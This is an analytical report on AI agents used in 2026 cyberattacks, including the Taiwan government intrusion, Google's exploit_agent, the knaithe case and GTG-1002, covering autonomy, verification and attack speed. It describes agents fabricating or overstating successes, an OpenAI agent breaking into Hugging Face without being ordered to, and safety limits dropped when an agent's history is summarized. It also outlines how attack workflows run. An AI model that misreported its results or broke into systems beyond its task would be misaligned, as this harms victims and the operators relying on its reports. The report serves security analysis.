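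The bulletin may therefore cover several attacks, with Dream's archive recording only one of them. If so, the human part of what the ministry called a "hybrid" could have taken place in an attack that Dream never saw. Alternatively, the same operators may have done some work by hand that left no trace in the archive. The bulletin counts 145 reported incidents for the month, 62 of them from exercises, but doesn't give a separate figure for those that involved agents.

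### Near-autonomous, fully autonomous or hybrid

The claim of full autonomy grew stronger as the story spread. The Financial Times' opening lines, which appear in OODA Loop's *China-linked hackers hit Taiwan in unprecedented ‘autonomous’ AI cyber attack*, describe the attackers building "an autonomous hacking tool". Here "autonomous" describes the software, and the headline puts the word in quotation marks. The same day, Paganini wrote that the case looked like the first "fully autonomous, end-to-end" operation of its kind. Liu then reported that experts believed it was the first known fully autonomous attack on government agencies. The expert he names for this, Kenny Huang of the Taiwan Network Information Center, called it fully automated, and the article doesn't indicate that Huang had seen Dream's files.

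CPO Magazine went further and described the agents as responding to new defensive measures in real time. Other accounts describe the agents running into dead ends, not defenders responding to them, and the government's alerts began 16 days after the attack ended. SecureWorld used "fully autonomous" in its headline, but its article described "minimal human steering", which is closer to what Dream said.

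Dream's evidence supports part of the claim that the attack was fully autonomous. The agents changed tactics, researched alternatives and checked their findings without a person directing each step, and no published account describes an operator approving a break-in. The claim is true if the operators did nothing after launching the attack.

Kevin Surace's main reasons for preferring "near-autonomous" don't count against this, because people could have chosen the targets, set the goals and assembled the framework before the attack began. He also told SC Media that the AI then had "considerable operational freedom within that mission", which fits either label. Dream's point about the work of tuning doesn't count against it either, unless some of that work took place between waves.

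The ministry's statement is more relevant because it suggests that people took part in the hacking itself. An unnamed security researcher quoted in The Next Web's *Taiwan says AI agents helped hack its government in four days* also says "there's still a human in there somewhere", but doesn't specify what the human did. "Near-autonomous" is therefore the safer description, though it depends on a brief official statement that may cover more than one attack.

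"Hybrid" is compatible with "near-autonomous" but much vaguer. It would cover both an operator who stepped in once to fix a stalled login and one who broke in by hand and then used agents to copy files. The ministry says it has fully determined the attackers' methods, so it may know which is closer to what happened.

### How much one archive can support

Almost everything else known about the attack comes from Dream's 160-megabyte archive. Dozens of articles repeat the figures of 21 systems and 85 accounts, but they aren't independent evidence, because they take the figures from Dream or from the Financial Times, which Dream had briefed.

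Dream's best-supported finding is probably the theft of personnel records, because Paganini reports that the stolen data was in Traditional Chinese, and Dream could presumably examine at least some of it directly. The government could also compare the records with its own.

The numbers of systems and accounts are harder to assess because agents wrote some of the files. According to SecureWorld, the framework's logs describe several rounds of independent verification, but the framework's own agents did the verifying. Claude invented findings in the GTG-1002 campaign, which is a reason not to trust an agent's reports of success without checking them. Dream may have checked the figures against raw output from the systems, but the coverage contains no details of such a check.

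The evidence is weakest on who made the decisions, because an operator who gave instructions elsewhere might have left no trace in the archive. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic's records of Claude's use helped fill this gap. CyberScoop reports that the Taiwan attackers used open-source models, which people can run on their own machines, so perhaps no AI company has comparable records.

Dream also has a commercial interest in the case. Lagonsin reports that it works with governments and operators of critical infrastructure, and its chief business and strategy officer, Amir Becker, said of the attack that "governments simply aren't ready" for autonomous AI. Dream still chose the more cautious label when much of the press did not, which is mildly reassuring.

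### Who was behind it

The main clue is linguistic, and sources differ on the details. Tenable and Paganini report that the operators' internal communications were in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, while the stolen data was in Traditional Chinese. SecureWorld says the internal status reports were in Simplified Chinese and the analysis of the targets was in Traditional.

The Traditional Chinese in the stolen data helps to identify the victim, since governments in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau use that script. The Simplified Chinese may help to identify the attacker. A message that an operator typed is reasonable evidence of the language they work in, but a status report that an agent wrote is weaker evidence, because a language model can write in either script and may follow its settings or the material it is given. An attacker who wanted to look Chinese could also easily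 have the agent write in Simplified Chinese.

Tenable considered three explanations: a state-sponsored operation, a contractor or patriotic hacker with looser ties to the state, and a false flag, in which someone imitates another country's hackers. It considered a contractor or patriotic hacker most likely, with state sponsorship a close second. The use of free, public tools is only weak evidence for that ranking, because a state could use them too, partly to avoid leaving distinctive traces.

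Dream linked the attack to a Chinese-language operator but not to a state or a known group. The ministry said only that the attack came from overseas. When Tenable published its assessment in August, no second security company had corroborated a link to any Chinese state body.

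## Has any attack run with no person in the loop?

An attack has probably run with no person in the loop, at least up to the point of breaking in. In November 2026, Google reported on exploit_agent, a system that turned software patches into attacks and launched them without waiting for approval. There is much less public evidence about how often it succeeded, or who did the work after a break-in. In the case that Unit 42 published in July, investigators recovered a log of an agent working on its own, but the agent never broke in.

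### What Google had seen before November

In April, Sandra Joyce, a vice president at Google Threat Intelligence, did not think fully agentic attacks on a mass scale were widespread yet (Mitchell, 2026, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*). A few such attacks, or smaller ones, could still have happened by then.

In September Google made a firmer statement, but outlets reported it differently. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* says the company had not observed any fully autonomous, end-to-end attack on a real target. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, says much the same and treats the November report as a reversal of that statement. CyberInsider reports a narrower statement, that Google had not seen attackers run systems that both discover and exploit zero-days without people.

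The difference matters because exploit_agent attacks n-days, which are flaws the vendor has already patched. If CyberInsider's version is right, the September statement could still be true, because the coverage of the November report doesn't describe any system that finds and exploits zero-days unattended.

Google made its September statement about four weeks after Dream published its analysis of the Taiwan attack. Either Google didn't consider that attack fully autonomous, or it was speaking only about what its own investigators had seen.

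### What exploit_agent automated

Google Threat Intelligence Group described exploit_agent in *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, published on 16 November. Investigators had found it on an exposed staging server, a machine where attackers keep their tools and stolen data.

The system relies on the fact that a patch reveals something about the flaw it repairs. Suppose the maker of booking software for campsites releases an update that adds a check on who may open guests' invoices. Anyone who compares the old code with the new can guess that strangers can open the invoices at every campsite that hasn't installed the update. Security researchers have long made such comparisons by hand, but this takes skill, and turning a guess about the flaw into a working attack takes further work.

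According to Riley, exploit_agent makes these comparisons continuously for popular web applications. It uses several language models, including frontier models and ones that run locally. When it finds a likely flaw, it writes an exploit, or code to take advantage of the flaw, and runs it automatically.

Data on the server suggested that the operator was most interested in French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google has not named a group or a state. Its researchers think the operator or developer spoke Russian, because the code contained Russian comments. One comment, in a configuration file, told the user to enter access keys "right here, not in the chat".

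That comment suggests that a person was expected to set up the system. It also sounds like something a chatbot might write for a user who kept pasting keys into the conversation, so a model may have helped write the framework. If so, the comment would still be some evidence of the user's language, since chatbots usually reply in the language the user writes in, but it would be weak evidence of who designed the system.

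### How much success is documented

Matthews reports that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked. The stolen data on the server shows that the operator had victims, but not that exploit_agent was responsible for them. The server also held scripts for guessing passwords, so some or all of the data could have come from break-ins that didn't involve the agents.

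The best public evidence that the system worked is a comment by Kelli Vanderlee, one of the Google report's four authors. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), she said this was the first case Google had identified in which an attacker used language models to automate finding a vulnerability, writing the exploit and using it "to gain unauthorised access to organisations". The most natural reading is that the attacker got in, but she may have been describing only what the attacker was trying to do. In the same article, Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, more cautiously described a system set up to reach an "attempted break-in" without a person steering each step.

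Exploits written by AI may fail often. Matthews reports that some of the AI-generated exploits failed. Otto reports that after the developers of the programming language PHP patched two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, most of them probably AI-generated, and most didn't work. But failures matter less to an attacker whose system writes and tries exploits by itself, because nobody has to spend time on the attempts that fail.

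It therefore seems likely that exploit_agent broke into some websites, but the number could be two or two hundred.

### Why Google calls it the first

Google wrote that attackers had, for the first time, managed to "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation", two steps of an intrusion, with nobody in the loop. Otto's article reports more broadly that Google's analysts believed no human was in the loop "at any stage of the intrusion". The title of Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) doesn't limit the claim to particular stages either.

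What happened after a break-in is less clear. Otto lists scripts for exploring a victim's internal network and for installing web shells, small programs that let an attacker keep control of a web server. One script deleted rival attackers' web shells. Neither Otto nor Riley says whether the agents or a person started these scripts. Google's narrower claim would still be true if the operator had returned after each successful break-in and done everything else by hand.

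The earlier cases don't contradict that claim. The agents in Taiwan got in through misconfigurations and weak passwords, so they didn't need to find a flaw in a product and write an exploit for it. The agent in the Unit 42 case used attack code that other people had published, and it failed. Google could therefore be right that exploit_agent was the first of its kind, even if the whole Taiwan attack ran without a person. Vanderlee said only that it was the first example Google had identified, so there may have been earlier ones that nobody noticed.

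### Which choices people still made

The checklist from the earlier cases gives these answers for exploit_agent.

| Decision | Who made it with exploit_agent |
|---|---|
| Choosing the target | People probably chose the kind of website; unclear who chose each one |
| Setting the goal | People, though the goal itself is unclear |
| Building the framework | People, possibly with a model's help |
| Picking the technique | The agents, within a general method that people had chosen |
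| Approving escalation | People approved the break-ins in advance; unclear for later moves |
| Judging results | The agents judged which patches revealed a flaw; unclear who reviewed the stolen data |
| Deciding to stop | Unclear |

The victims were concentrated in three French industries, which suggests that somebody gave the system a list of targets or told it where to look. A system that attacked every website running an unpatched application would probably have found victims all over the world. However, the data comes from a single server, and another installation could have had different targets.

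Information Age reports that the tool could launch an attack without approval or further instructions. Whoever set it up had therefore agreed to the break-ins before anyone knew which flaws it would find. In the GTG-1002 campaign, by contrast, operators approved each move from reconnaissance to exploitation.

The operator also gave up control over timing. The system watches continuously for patches, so an attack can begin when a vendor releases an update, and the operator might not know about it until stolen data arrives. This kind of break-in counts as fully autonomous if the term means that no person acts between an attack's launch and its result, and if the launch is taken to be when the operator switched the system on.

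But exploit_agent seems to have had less freedom than the agents in some earlier cases. As Riley and Otto describe it, the system always compares the code, infers the flaw, drafts the exploit and runs it, in that order. It resembles a script in which models carry out the difficult steps, so an attack can have no person in the loop and still leave its agents few choices. The agents in Taiwan, by contrast, changed tactics and researched new ones when a route failed.

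### The operator called knaithe

Unit 42 describes in much more detail an agent that did have such choices. Its July 2026 case concerns a Chinese-speaking operator based in Zhuhai, who uses the names knaithe and KnYuan and describes himself as a security researcher. He ran a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek in Hermes Agent, one of the two open-source projects behind the Taiwan framework, and sent it instructions through Telegram.

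The recovered session dates from 7 May. The agent began with Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and found 84 installations. After its attempts failed, it wrote in its notes that it could exploit "probably 0" of them and should look for flaws affecting more systems.

The agent chose n8n, a tool for automating routine office tasks, partly because 258 people had starred a page with published code for attacking a flaw in it. The agent took the stars as a sign that attackers were already using the flaw widely, but they may show only that people found the code interesting. The agent's better reason was that a search had found 647,017 n8n installations worldwide.

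Both attacks failed because they needed settings that the targets did not have. With n8n, the agent realised how much the login requirement mattered only after it had chosen the product and begun probing systems. It then scanned more than 50 other Chinese installations and found no open form. A similar requirement had just blocked its Langflow attack, so an experienced hacker would probably have checked for this earlier.

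The session data ends there, so it isn't clear whether the agent gave up, the operator stopped it or the work continued somewhere else.

Unit 42 concludes that the workflow confirms a "functional, end-to-end autonomous offensive capability". That seems too strong. The agent went from finding targets to attempting exploitation with no recorded help, which is impressive. But it never got far enough to steal a password, move through a network or copy data, so the attack doesn't show that an agent can do those things.

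Unit 42 also argues that "the margin of failure was narrow", because targets with weaker settings would have been vulnerable. None of the systems the agent tried had the settings it needed, which counts against this claim, but the agent sampled only about 100 of the 25,209 Chinese installations on its list. If one installation in a thousand was vulnerable, a sample of 100 would include at least one only about 10 percent of the time, even though there would be about 25 in China and nearly 650 worldwide. The agent may have needed to try more systems as much as it needed more skill. Unit 42 thinks the operator let it narrow the search to save computing resources.

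Unit 42's estimate of the time saved is less convincing. Unit 42 writes that the system did "hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in mere minutes", but gives no basis for the hundreds of hours. The analysis consisted mainly of comparing ten product families, looking up published attack code and checking the versions of a few dozen systems. A skilled person with ordinary scanning tools could probably do that in a day or two.

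### Where autonomy stopped

The operator did much better when he ran the attacks himself. He took data from three organisations through a flaw in a Citrix networking product, and ran commands on 11 installations of Marimo, a programming notebook. He also attacked nine servers running Apache Tomcat, a web server program, and three systems that provide remote access to private networks, but Unit 42 doesn't list any of those 12 as confirmed compromises.

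The case is only weak evidence that agents can find targets but people still have to break in, because the agent found just four systems running vulnerable versions, one of Langflow and three of n8n. Unit 42 counted more than 460 targets across the automated and manual attacks, with 14 confirmed compromises, or about 3 percent. If each attempt had a 3 percent chance of success, anyone attacking four systems would fail on all of them about 88 percent of the time.

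The operator and the agent also attacked different products. The Citrix and Marimo flaws may have been easier to exploit on the systems the operator found, in which case the agent might have succeeded with them too. A fair comparison would give both the same flaws and targets, which Unit 42 could not arrange after the fact.

A model may also have helped the operator find or exploit the weaknesses that he attacked by hand. Unit 42 found signs that he had used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, in the folders where he developed exploits, and considered it notable that these folders matched his successful campaigns. It couldn't confirm that he had used Codex there because he had turned off the storage of responses. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. The operator also maintained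 a tool that used DeepSeek to pick out exploitable flaws from newly published ones.

The operator may have divided the work partly by how much he cared about each target. The agent attacked Chinese systems indiscriminately. The operator himself attacked a Malaysian government body over several days, adjusting his approach as he went and later returning through a proxy to hide his address. He might have kept even a capable agent out of the Malaysian attack, since a clumsy attempt could have alerted the victim.

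Agents can therefore probably break in alone, at least in some cases. Claude exploited targets for GTG-1002 once people had approved it, and exploit_agent's operator seems to have removed even that approval. In the knaithe case, one agent failed at this stage with two particular products. That doesn't show how the agent would have performed inside a network, where an attacker has more to lose from a mistake and more decisions to make.

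### Other campaigns in 2026

Several other cases fall between a person using AI tools and an attack running unattended. *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure*, by the security company VULONE, describes a single operator with an exposed server. Most of the other cases come from Google's reports. The PaperCut campaign, which the security company GreyNoise tracked, exploited flaws in software that organisations use to manage printers.

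| Campaign | Human role | Agent or model role | Confirmed result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on government and industry across Asia | One operator ran the campaign | Drove 66 operations in 16 days | Reached 48 systems | VULONE |
| PaperCut, from late August | Unclear | Tested known flaws and compiled target lists; probably built the exploits | Hit hundreds of organisations; the attacker gained administrator control of at least one network | Riley; Information Age |
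| Intrusion in the US aerospace sector | A person or group used the CAIRN framework during the intrusion | Automated some steps | An intrusion, with no reported damage | Riley |
| Scanning of organisations in Asia, late August to early October | Customised a platform based on PentAGI | Looked for vulnerabilities | Scanning only | Riley |
| Chinese-linked espionage group, reported in September | Tried to build an agent for reconnaissance | None in a real attack | None; the work did not get past attempts to build it | CyberInsider |

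The PaperCut campaign has the largest reported effect, but its size doesn't show how autonomous it was. Attackers have long used ordinary scripts to hit hundreds of organisations once they have a working exploit. The models seem to have contributed by preparing the exploits and the target lists, and a person could have reviewed both before the attack began.

VULONE's figure of 66 operations shows that agents let one person do a lot, but it is compatible with close supervision. It works out at about four operations a day. If each had needed four to six human decisions, as Anthropic estimated for a GTG-1002 campaign, the operator would have made roughly 17 to 25 decisions a day. One person could manage that comfortably, especially if some approvals took only a couple of minutes.

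CAIRN and PentAGI are open-source frameworks for penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. Riley reports that attackers use such frameworks to automate individual steps of live intrusions. This use is more limited than exploit_agent's, and perhaps more common, because attackers can hand over the tedious parts without trusting the software with the whole operation. According to Matthews, Google expects the need for human involvement to fall as the tools improve.

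### The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and software. Otto writes that the incident did not appear to have specific targets. It doesn't belong in the table of campaigns because apparently no attacker ordered it.

On the checklist, the Hugging Face incident was more autonomous in one respect than any of the deliberate attacks, because no person seems to have chosen the victim or set breaking in as a goal. The operators of exploit_agent and the Taiwan framework wanted to break into somebody's systems, even if they left the details to agents. People had still built the Hugging Face incident's agent and started it, so humans were involved.

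As defined here, the break-in was fully autonomous if nobody acted between the agent's launch and the break-in, whether or not anyone intended it. Some people may prefer not to call an unintended break-in an attack, since an attack normally has an attacker, but Hugging Face would have had to investigate and repair the damage either way.

Intent affects what we can infer from the incident about criminal use. An accidental break-in shows that an agent can break in, but not that a criminal could direct it at a chosen bank and get the records they wanted. Criminals need an agent that is reliable as well as capable. AI companies have nearly the opposite worry, that an agent can cause harm even when its operators never asked for an attack.

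It also affects who is responsible. Whoever aimed exploit_agent at the French websites is the obvious culprit in that case. Here there may be no such person, which leaves the company that built and ran the agent. California has sued OpenAI over what CyberScoop called its agents' "summer hacking spree", so a court may have to decide how far a developer is liable for a break-in that nobody ordered.

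## How do attacking agents go wrong, and what do verification and scoring change?

Attacking agents report successes they haven't had, follow false leads and repeat attempts that have already failed. In long runs they can also lose track of what they were doing. An attack framework can catch some of these errors by making agents test each finding again, and it can then rank the findings that pass. Retesting works well when a simple test settles the question, such as whether a password opens an account. It is less clear how well retesting works in other cases, because the main example from a real attack comes from a framework's own logs.

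### Invented and overstated results

Anthropic reported that Claude overstated or made up findings in the GTG-1002 campaign. For example, Claude claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and it presented public information as critical discoveries.

An attacker can detect the false credentials just by trying them. A supposedly secret document is harder to check. It may be genuine, and Claude may really have copied it from the target's systems, but it is useless to a spy if the company put it on its website years ago. No test against the target would reveal this, so somebody has to find out what is already public and decide whether the rest matters.

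Anthropic didn't publish how often either error occurred, but Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) counted false claims in a laboratory in *From Assistant to Agent*. They gave three AI systems for penetration testing 20 practice targets, told them which publicly known flaw to use on each, and asked for proof of a break-in, such as the contents of a particular file. Each system tried every target three times with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and three times with its GPT-5.1, for a total of 360 runs. The systems reported success in 132 runs, but the researchers accepted only 69 of those claims after reading every log.

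The systems claimed success in 22 percent of the runs that the researchers counted as failures. Some of these false claims were based on guesses, and others on an odd response that the system mistook for proof. The researchers were stricter than a criminal would be, because they also rejected proof that a system had obtained without exploiting the assigned flaw. Both models are at least a year old, and newer ones probably make fewer false claims.

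### Repeated dead ends and drift

Yu and colleagues' logs also show how runs went wrong. One system mistook the assigned flaw in a monitoring product for a flaw in a database tool, and kept looking for the database tool's pages. In another run, the connection to the target kept timing out, so the system started checking the connection and guessing at protocols, and never got back to the flaw. In a third, the system retried an edit that had just failed, despite an instruction in the error message not to.

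Agents can also complete several stages of an attack but fail to connect them. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) analyses 200 failed attempts by five systems. In some, the agent found credentials during reconnaissance but no longer had them when it needed them to break in. In others, it committed to one route too early and missed an easier one.

This is one form of agent drift, in which an agent on a long run gradually departs from its goal or from facts already established. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) describes an example from an older system. For about two-thirds of its run, the system kept scanning the same service and analysing the same recording of network traffic, as if for the first time. It then found a web address, mistook it for a memory address, and spent the rest of the run pursuing it as one.

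The same study also gives the best reason not to treat such failures as permanent. All of the newer system's autonomous trials that the researchers included in their comparison succeeded, so they could analyse only the older system's failures. The targets were practice machines, for which people often publish solutions, so the newer system might do worse on a real network. But looping and forgetting seem to depend heavily on the model and the framework.

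An agent can also drift from its goal while its technical work remains good. It might start treating a step towards the goal as the goal itself, for example by collecting passwords long after it has the one it needs. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested for drift in a stock-trading simulation, where agents had to maximise a hedge fund's profits. Recent models mostly kept to the goal when the researchers pressured them to abandon it. But when the researchers gave them the record of a weaker agent that had drifted, the models often drifted too.

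That result matters for attack frameworks because their agents work from each other's notes. The exploit_agent system, for instance, combined frontier models with local models, which are often weaker. A strong model could copy bad behavior from a weak one, although none of the documented attacks shows this.

*Agent Drift* (2026) projects that as agents in a multi-agent system drift, their task success falls by 42 percent and they need 3.2 times as much human intervention. These figures come from a simulation and depend on its assumptions about drift, not on measurements of real agents.

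### Why errors build up

The usual explanation for failures in long runs is that small errors compound. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and any error ruins the run, it will complete a 100-step task only 37 percent of the time.

Most attacks tolerate more errors than this. A failed login is obvious, and the agent can try something else. If it notices and repairs nine errors out of ten, its chance of completing the 100 steps rises to 90 percent. A small improvement in checking can therefore make a long operation much more likely to succeed, even if the agent makes as many mistakes as before.

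Unnoticed errors do the most damage because later work builds on them. If an agent wrongly records that a server runs an old version of a program, other agents could spend hours on attacks that only work against that version. The framework's memory, which is supposed to stop agents from forgetting, would also preserve the mistake.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, treats errors as independent as a useful starting assumption, but notes that in real runs they often are not. It cites a test in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes collapsed into a loop from which it rarely recovered. The collapses did not clearly coincide with the model running out of room for its notes, so a larger memory might not prevent them.

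If attacking agents behave similarly, most would work well and a few would waste computing power. The operator would not need to check every step, but something would have to identify the failing agents and stop them.

An agent can also lose instructions when the record of a long run is summarized to fit within what the model can read at once. Chen and colleagues describe research in which the summary left out safety limits that an agent had been given at the start, because nothing in the run had made them relevant. An attacker's own instructions, such as an order to leave one particular system alone, could disappear in the same way.

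These problems help explain why GTG-1002 kept people involved. Anthropic writes that Claude's fabrications required "careful validation of all claimed results", and the operators gave approval just before steps where a mistake would have had serious consequences.

However, an operator who spent two minutes on a report could not have retested everything in it. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, Claude had already tested the attack, and the test made the target send back a signal. That signal is much better evidence than Claude's opinion that the attack should work. The operators may therefore have relied on such tests to verify Claude's findings, and reviewed the reports mainly to decide whether to go ahead.

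### The Taiwan framework's checks

The framework used against Taiwan's government had a more elaborate system. According to SecureWorld, it scored each finding on how likely it was to be real, based on evidence such as a positive result from a scanning tool. It also scored each attack path, a sequence of steps leading to some part of the government's network, based on how much of the path the agents had already confirmed and how likely something was to block the rest. Cardiet (2026) reports in *Five AI attacks. The same three blind spots* that the framework ranked 14 paths.

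According to the framework's logs, a finding had to pass six rounds of independent verification before it counted as confirmed. Lagonsin adds that separate agents did the rechecking. They discarded seven false positives during the campaign. One was a suspected SQL injection, a flaw that lets an outsider pass commands to the database behind a website, but the agents later determined that it was only a mail server timing out.

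Security Buzz's *AI Agents Autonomously Breached Taiwan Government Networks in Four Days* calls this a suspected "blind" SQL injection, in which the attacker can't see the database's answer and has to infer it from how the website behaves, for example from a delay. A slow mail server could cause a similar delay every time. If it did, repeating the same test six times could have made the agents more confident in a flaw that did not exist. They presumably ran a different test or examined the error more closely, but the coverage doesn't specify which.

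SecureWorld also lists "manual confirmation" among the evidence that could raise a finding's score. This may mean only that an agent tested the flaw directly instead of relying on a scanner. If it means a person checked the finding, people were more involved in the attack than most accounts suggest.

The framework forecast a 99 percent chance of success for its most successful path, which used stolen employee passwords to reach internal systems. The passwords then worked for 84 of the 85 accounts, or 98.8 percent. Cardiet reports that Dream validated this rate itself, while the attack's other counts came from the framework's reports.

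The two percentages measure different things, even though they nearly match. The 99 percent was the chance that the path would work, not the share of accounts expected to work. All 85 accounts also depended on the same single sign-on setting, which let government employees into internal systems with no extra authentication step. Testing the first account therefore revealed most of what testing all 85 could, so the result is closer to one correct forecast than to 84.

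One correct forecast is weak evidence that the framework's scores are reliable. Even if paths it scored at 99 percent worked only 70 percent of the time, this one would still have had a 70 percent chance of working. The published example is also the most successful path, so it was likely to make the scoring look good. The scores and outcomes of the other 13 paths would be much more informative.

It would also help to know when the framework made the forecast. Its score for a path rose as agents confirmed more of the steps, so a 99 percent rating could partly have reflected what the agents already knew. If they had already tried even one account on an internal system, predicting that the others would work took little skill.

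The checks caught seven false positives, but that count doesn't show how many they missed. Catching seven would be very good if the agents made eight errors in total, and almost useless if they made 100. The agents may also have discarded real weaknesses by mistake, and an attacker couldn't easily tell.

Dream's report may include an agent's overstated claim. Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck points out in TechRadar that Dream's summary mentions installed backdoors, but in its detailed account, authentication blocked the web shell that would have served as one. An agent may have recorded a backdoor that it failed to install. But the mistake could also be Dream's, or "backdoor" could refer to the forgotten test pages that let the agents in without a password.

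Cardiet also reports that Dream's spokesperson told CSO Online the research had found no evidence of a confirmed breach of "the entity's systems", without naming the entity. This seems to conflict with CyberScoop's quotation of Dream describing "confirmed, real-world compromises against state infrastructure". The spokesperson may have meant only one of the organisations involved, but it isn't clear which.

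The checks may also have contributed less to the break-ins than the attention they received suggests. The agents got in with guessed passwords and through pages that issued a valid login to anyone who requested one, and success is easy to recognise in both cases. Verification matters more for subtle flaws in code, but the agents' search of the login system's sample code led to no confirmed break-in. The checks probably still saved the agents from spending time on false leads.

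### The arithmetic of false positives

A check can judge most bug reports correctly and still pass mostly false ones if real flaws are rare enough. Suppose a software company receives 1,000 bug reports from AI tools, and 20 describe real flaws. A check that passes 90 percent of real reports and 5 percent of false ones would pass 18 real reports and 49 false ones.

| Reports left | Real | False | Share that are real |
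|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| After one check | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| After a second, independent check | about 16 | 2 or 3 | 87% |
| After a second check that shares half of the first one's mistakes | about 16 | about 26 | 39% |

After one check, nearly three-quarters of the remaining reports are still false, because the check lets through 5% of the 980 false reports, or 49, and only 18 real ones. The second check helps much more because few false reports are left for it to let through.

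By the same arithmetic, agents' claims of success would be less reliable where real successes are rarer than in the laboratory. In Yu and colleagues' study, nearly one run in five succeeded, and slightly over half of the systems' claims of success were true. If only one run in 50 had succeeded, and the systems had still claimed success in 22 percent of the failures, only about 9 percent of their claims would have been true. An agent that scans thousands of well-maintained systems for a rare flaw may have a similarly low success rate.

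Further checks also reject some real reports. If every report had to pass six independent checks of the same quality, almost no false reports would remain after the third, but the company would have lost nearly half of its real ones by the sixth. The Taiwan framework did not necessarily lose half of the weaknesses it found, because its six rounds may have tested different things or passed nearly every real finding. The number of rounds is therefore weak evidence of how good the checks were.

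The second check in the table is so effective only because it is independent of the first, so a mistake in the first doesn't make the same mistake more likely in the second. A model's check of its own work usually isn't independent. Suppose a model reports a flaw in an invoice page because it is mistaken about who is supposed to have access. If the company asks it to look again, it will probably make the same mistake. In the last row, half of the false reports that passed the first check also pass the second for the same reason, so the share of real reports rises only to 39 percent, instead of 87.

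Research on language models supports this. Chen and colleagues cite findings that models don't reliably correct their own reasoning without outside evidence. They also describe an experiment in which a group of three different monitors (AI models that watch another AI for harmful behaviour) did 2.4 times better than three copies of the same one. Checking a suspected flaw is a different task, but copies of one model are likely to share blind spots there too.

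For this reason, it isn't enough that separate agents did the rechecking in Taiwan, because they could all have run on the same model and read the same notes. Hogue-Spears says that Dream's report doesn't identify the model, so outsiders can't tell how independent the six rounds were. The agents did overturn at least one earlier conclusion when they discarded the mail-server error.

### How much human judgment can checks replace?

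Automated verification can replace people most easily where the result of an attack is clear. Trying a password shows whether it works, and the contents of a file that only an intruder could have read are good proof of a break-in. The framework can now run these checks, which people once had to do for the agent.

Other questions have no such test. Defenders sometimes set up decoy servers full of invented records to catch intruders. An agent that broke into one could pass every check, because the login would work and the files would be there. To recognise the decoy, it would still have to notice that the records were suspiciously easy to get. GTG-1002's operators faced a milder version of this problem when Claude presented public information as an important discovery.

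People can also build their judgment into the checks. Dream, quoted by CyberScoop, saw the framework's ranking and self-correction as signs of tuning. Somebody had to decide what counted as good evidence and when a path was promising enough to pursue. Good decisions would have let the operators supervise less once the attack was running, while bad ones could have led the agents to repeat the same error in every wave.

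Verification therefore replaces a large part of the routine checking, but less of the judgment about what a finding is worth.

### Volume instead of accuracy

An attacker may not need accurate agents if each attempt takes little enough effort. Justin Elze makes a version of this argument in TrustedSec's *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire*, where "volume of fire" means the number and breadth of attempts a framework can make. Many organisations have old or custom-built applications that nobody has tested thoroughly. These were fairly safe because examining one took an expert hours and the result was useful against only one victim. Elze points out that this protection depended only on the assumption that attackers wouldn't spend that time, and agents greatly reduce the time they need to spend.

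False positives are also less of a problem for attackers than for defenders. If the accounting company acts on a false report, an engineer may waste a morning on it. An attacker with the same 1,000 leads could have agents try them all without first working out which were real. An agent that gets into one target in 200 would probably fail against a particular bank, but it would get into about 50 of 10,000 targets.

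The argument has limits, and Elze acknowledges several of them. Repeated attempts improve accuracy when the model learns from the responses, but not when it keeps making the same mistaken assumption. In Yu and colleagues' study, one system attacked the same wrong page in two separate runs of the same task. Repeating an attempt like that adds little. Agents can also use a lot of computing power on a false lead.

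Making many attempts also makes agents easier to detect. Elze cites a Google investigation of ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration-testing platform that attackers have adopted, in which the agents left hundreds of log entries while trying to run commands on one web server. Attackers can slow down to attract less attention, but they then lose some of the extra attempts that compensate for their agents' mistakes.

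The approach therefore works better for criminals who will attack anyone than for spies who want the files of one ministry. But a single target can offer many chances. In Taiwan, the agents guessed passwords for many employees over several rounds. Most of those guesses could fail without setting the attackers back much, as long as nobody noticed and blocked them.

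## How much faster are the attacks seen in the wild?

AI agents clearly carry out some steps of an attack faster than a person could, but how much they shorten the whole attack is much less clear. Investigators have published times ranging from 31 seconds to 11 days, but most of these measure different things, and none comes with a time for people attacking the same target. Attackers probably save the most time when an operation no longer waits for people to make decisions, so the speed of an attack depends partly on how autonomous it is.

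### Four intervals that reports mix up

For reconnaissance and exploitation, the most important interval is the time from the attacker's first look at a target to first access. It is also the hardest to measure, because scanning is so constant that a victim can rarely tell which scan came from the eventual intruder. The two best-known sets of figures on attack speed, from Mandiant and the security company CrowdStrike, include no headline average for it.

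Time to exploit is the time from a vulnerability's disclosure or patch to its first known exploitation, so it describes a flaw rather than an attack on any one victim. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), Mandiant's annual summary of its investigations, estimates that the average for 2025 was −7 days. Those investigations took more than 500,000 hours that year. The average is negative because attackers often exploited flaws before the vendor released a patch.

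An agent that works from patches, as exploit_agent did, can bring the time to exploit closer to zero but never below it. The average can also obscure variation between flaws. If attackers exploit one flaw 45 days before its patch and two others 12 days after theirs, the average is −7 days, even though prompt patching would have protected people from two of the three.

Breakout time is the time an attacker takes to move from the first system they access to another. CrowdStrike (2026) reports an average of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025, "a 65% increase in speed from 2024". That implies an average of about 48 minutes in 2024, so breakout time fell by about 40 percent. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds.

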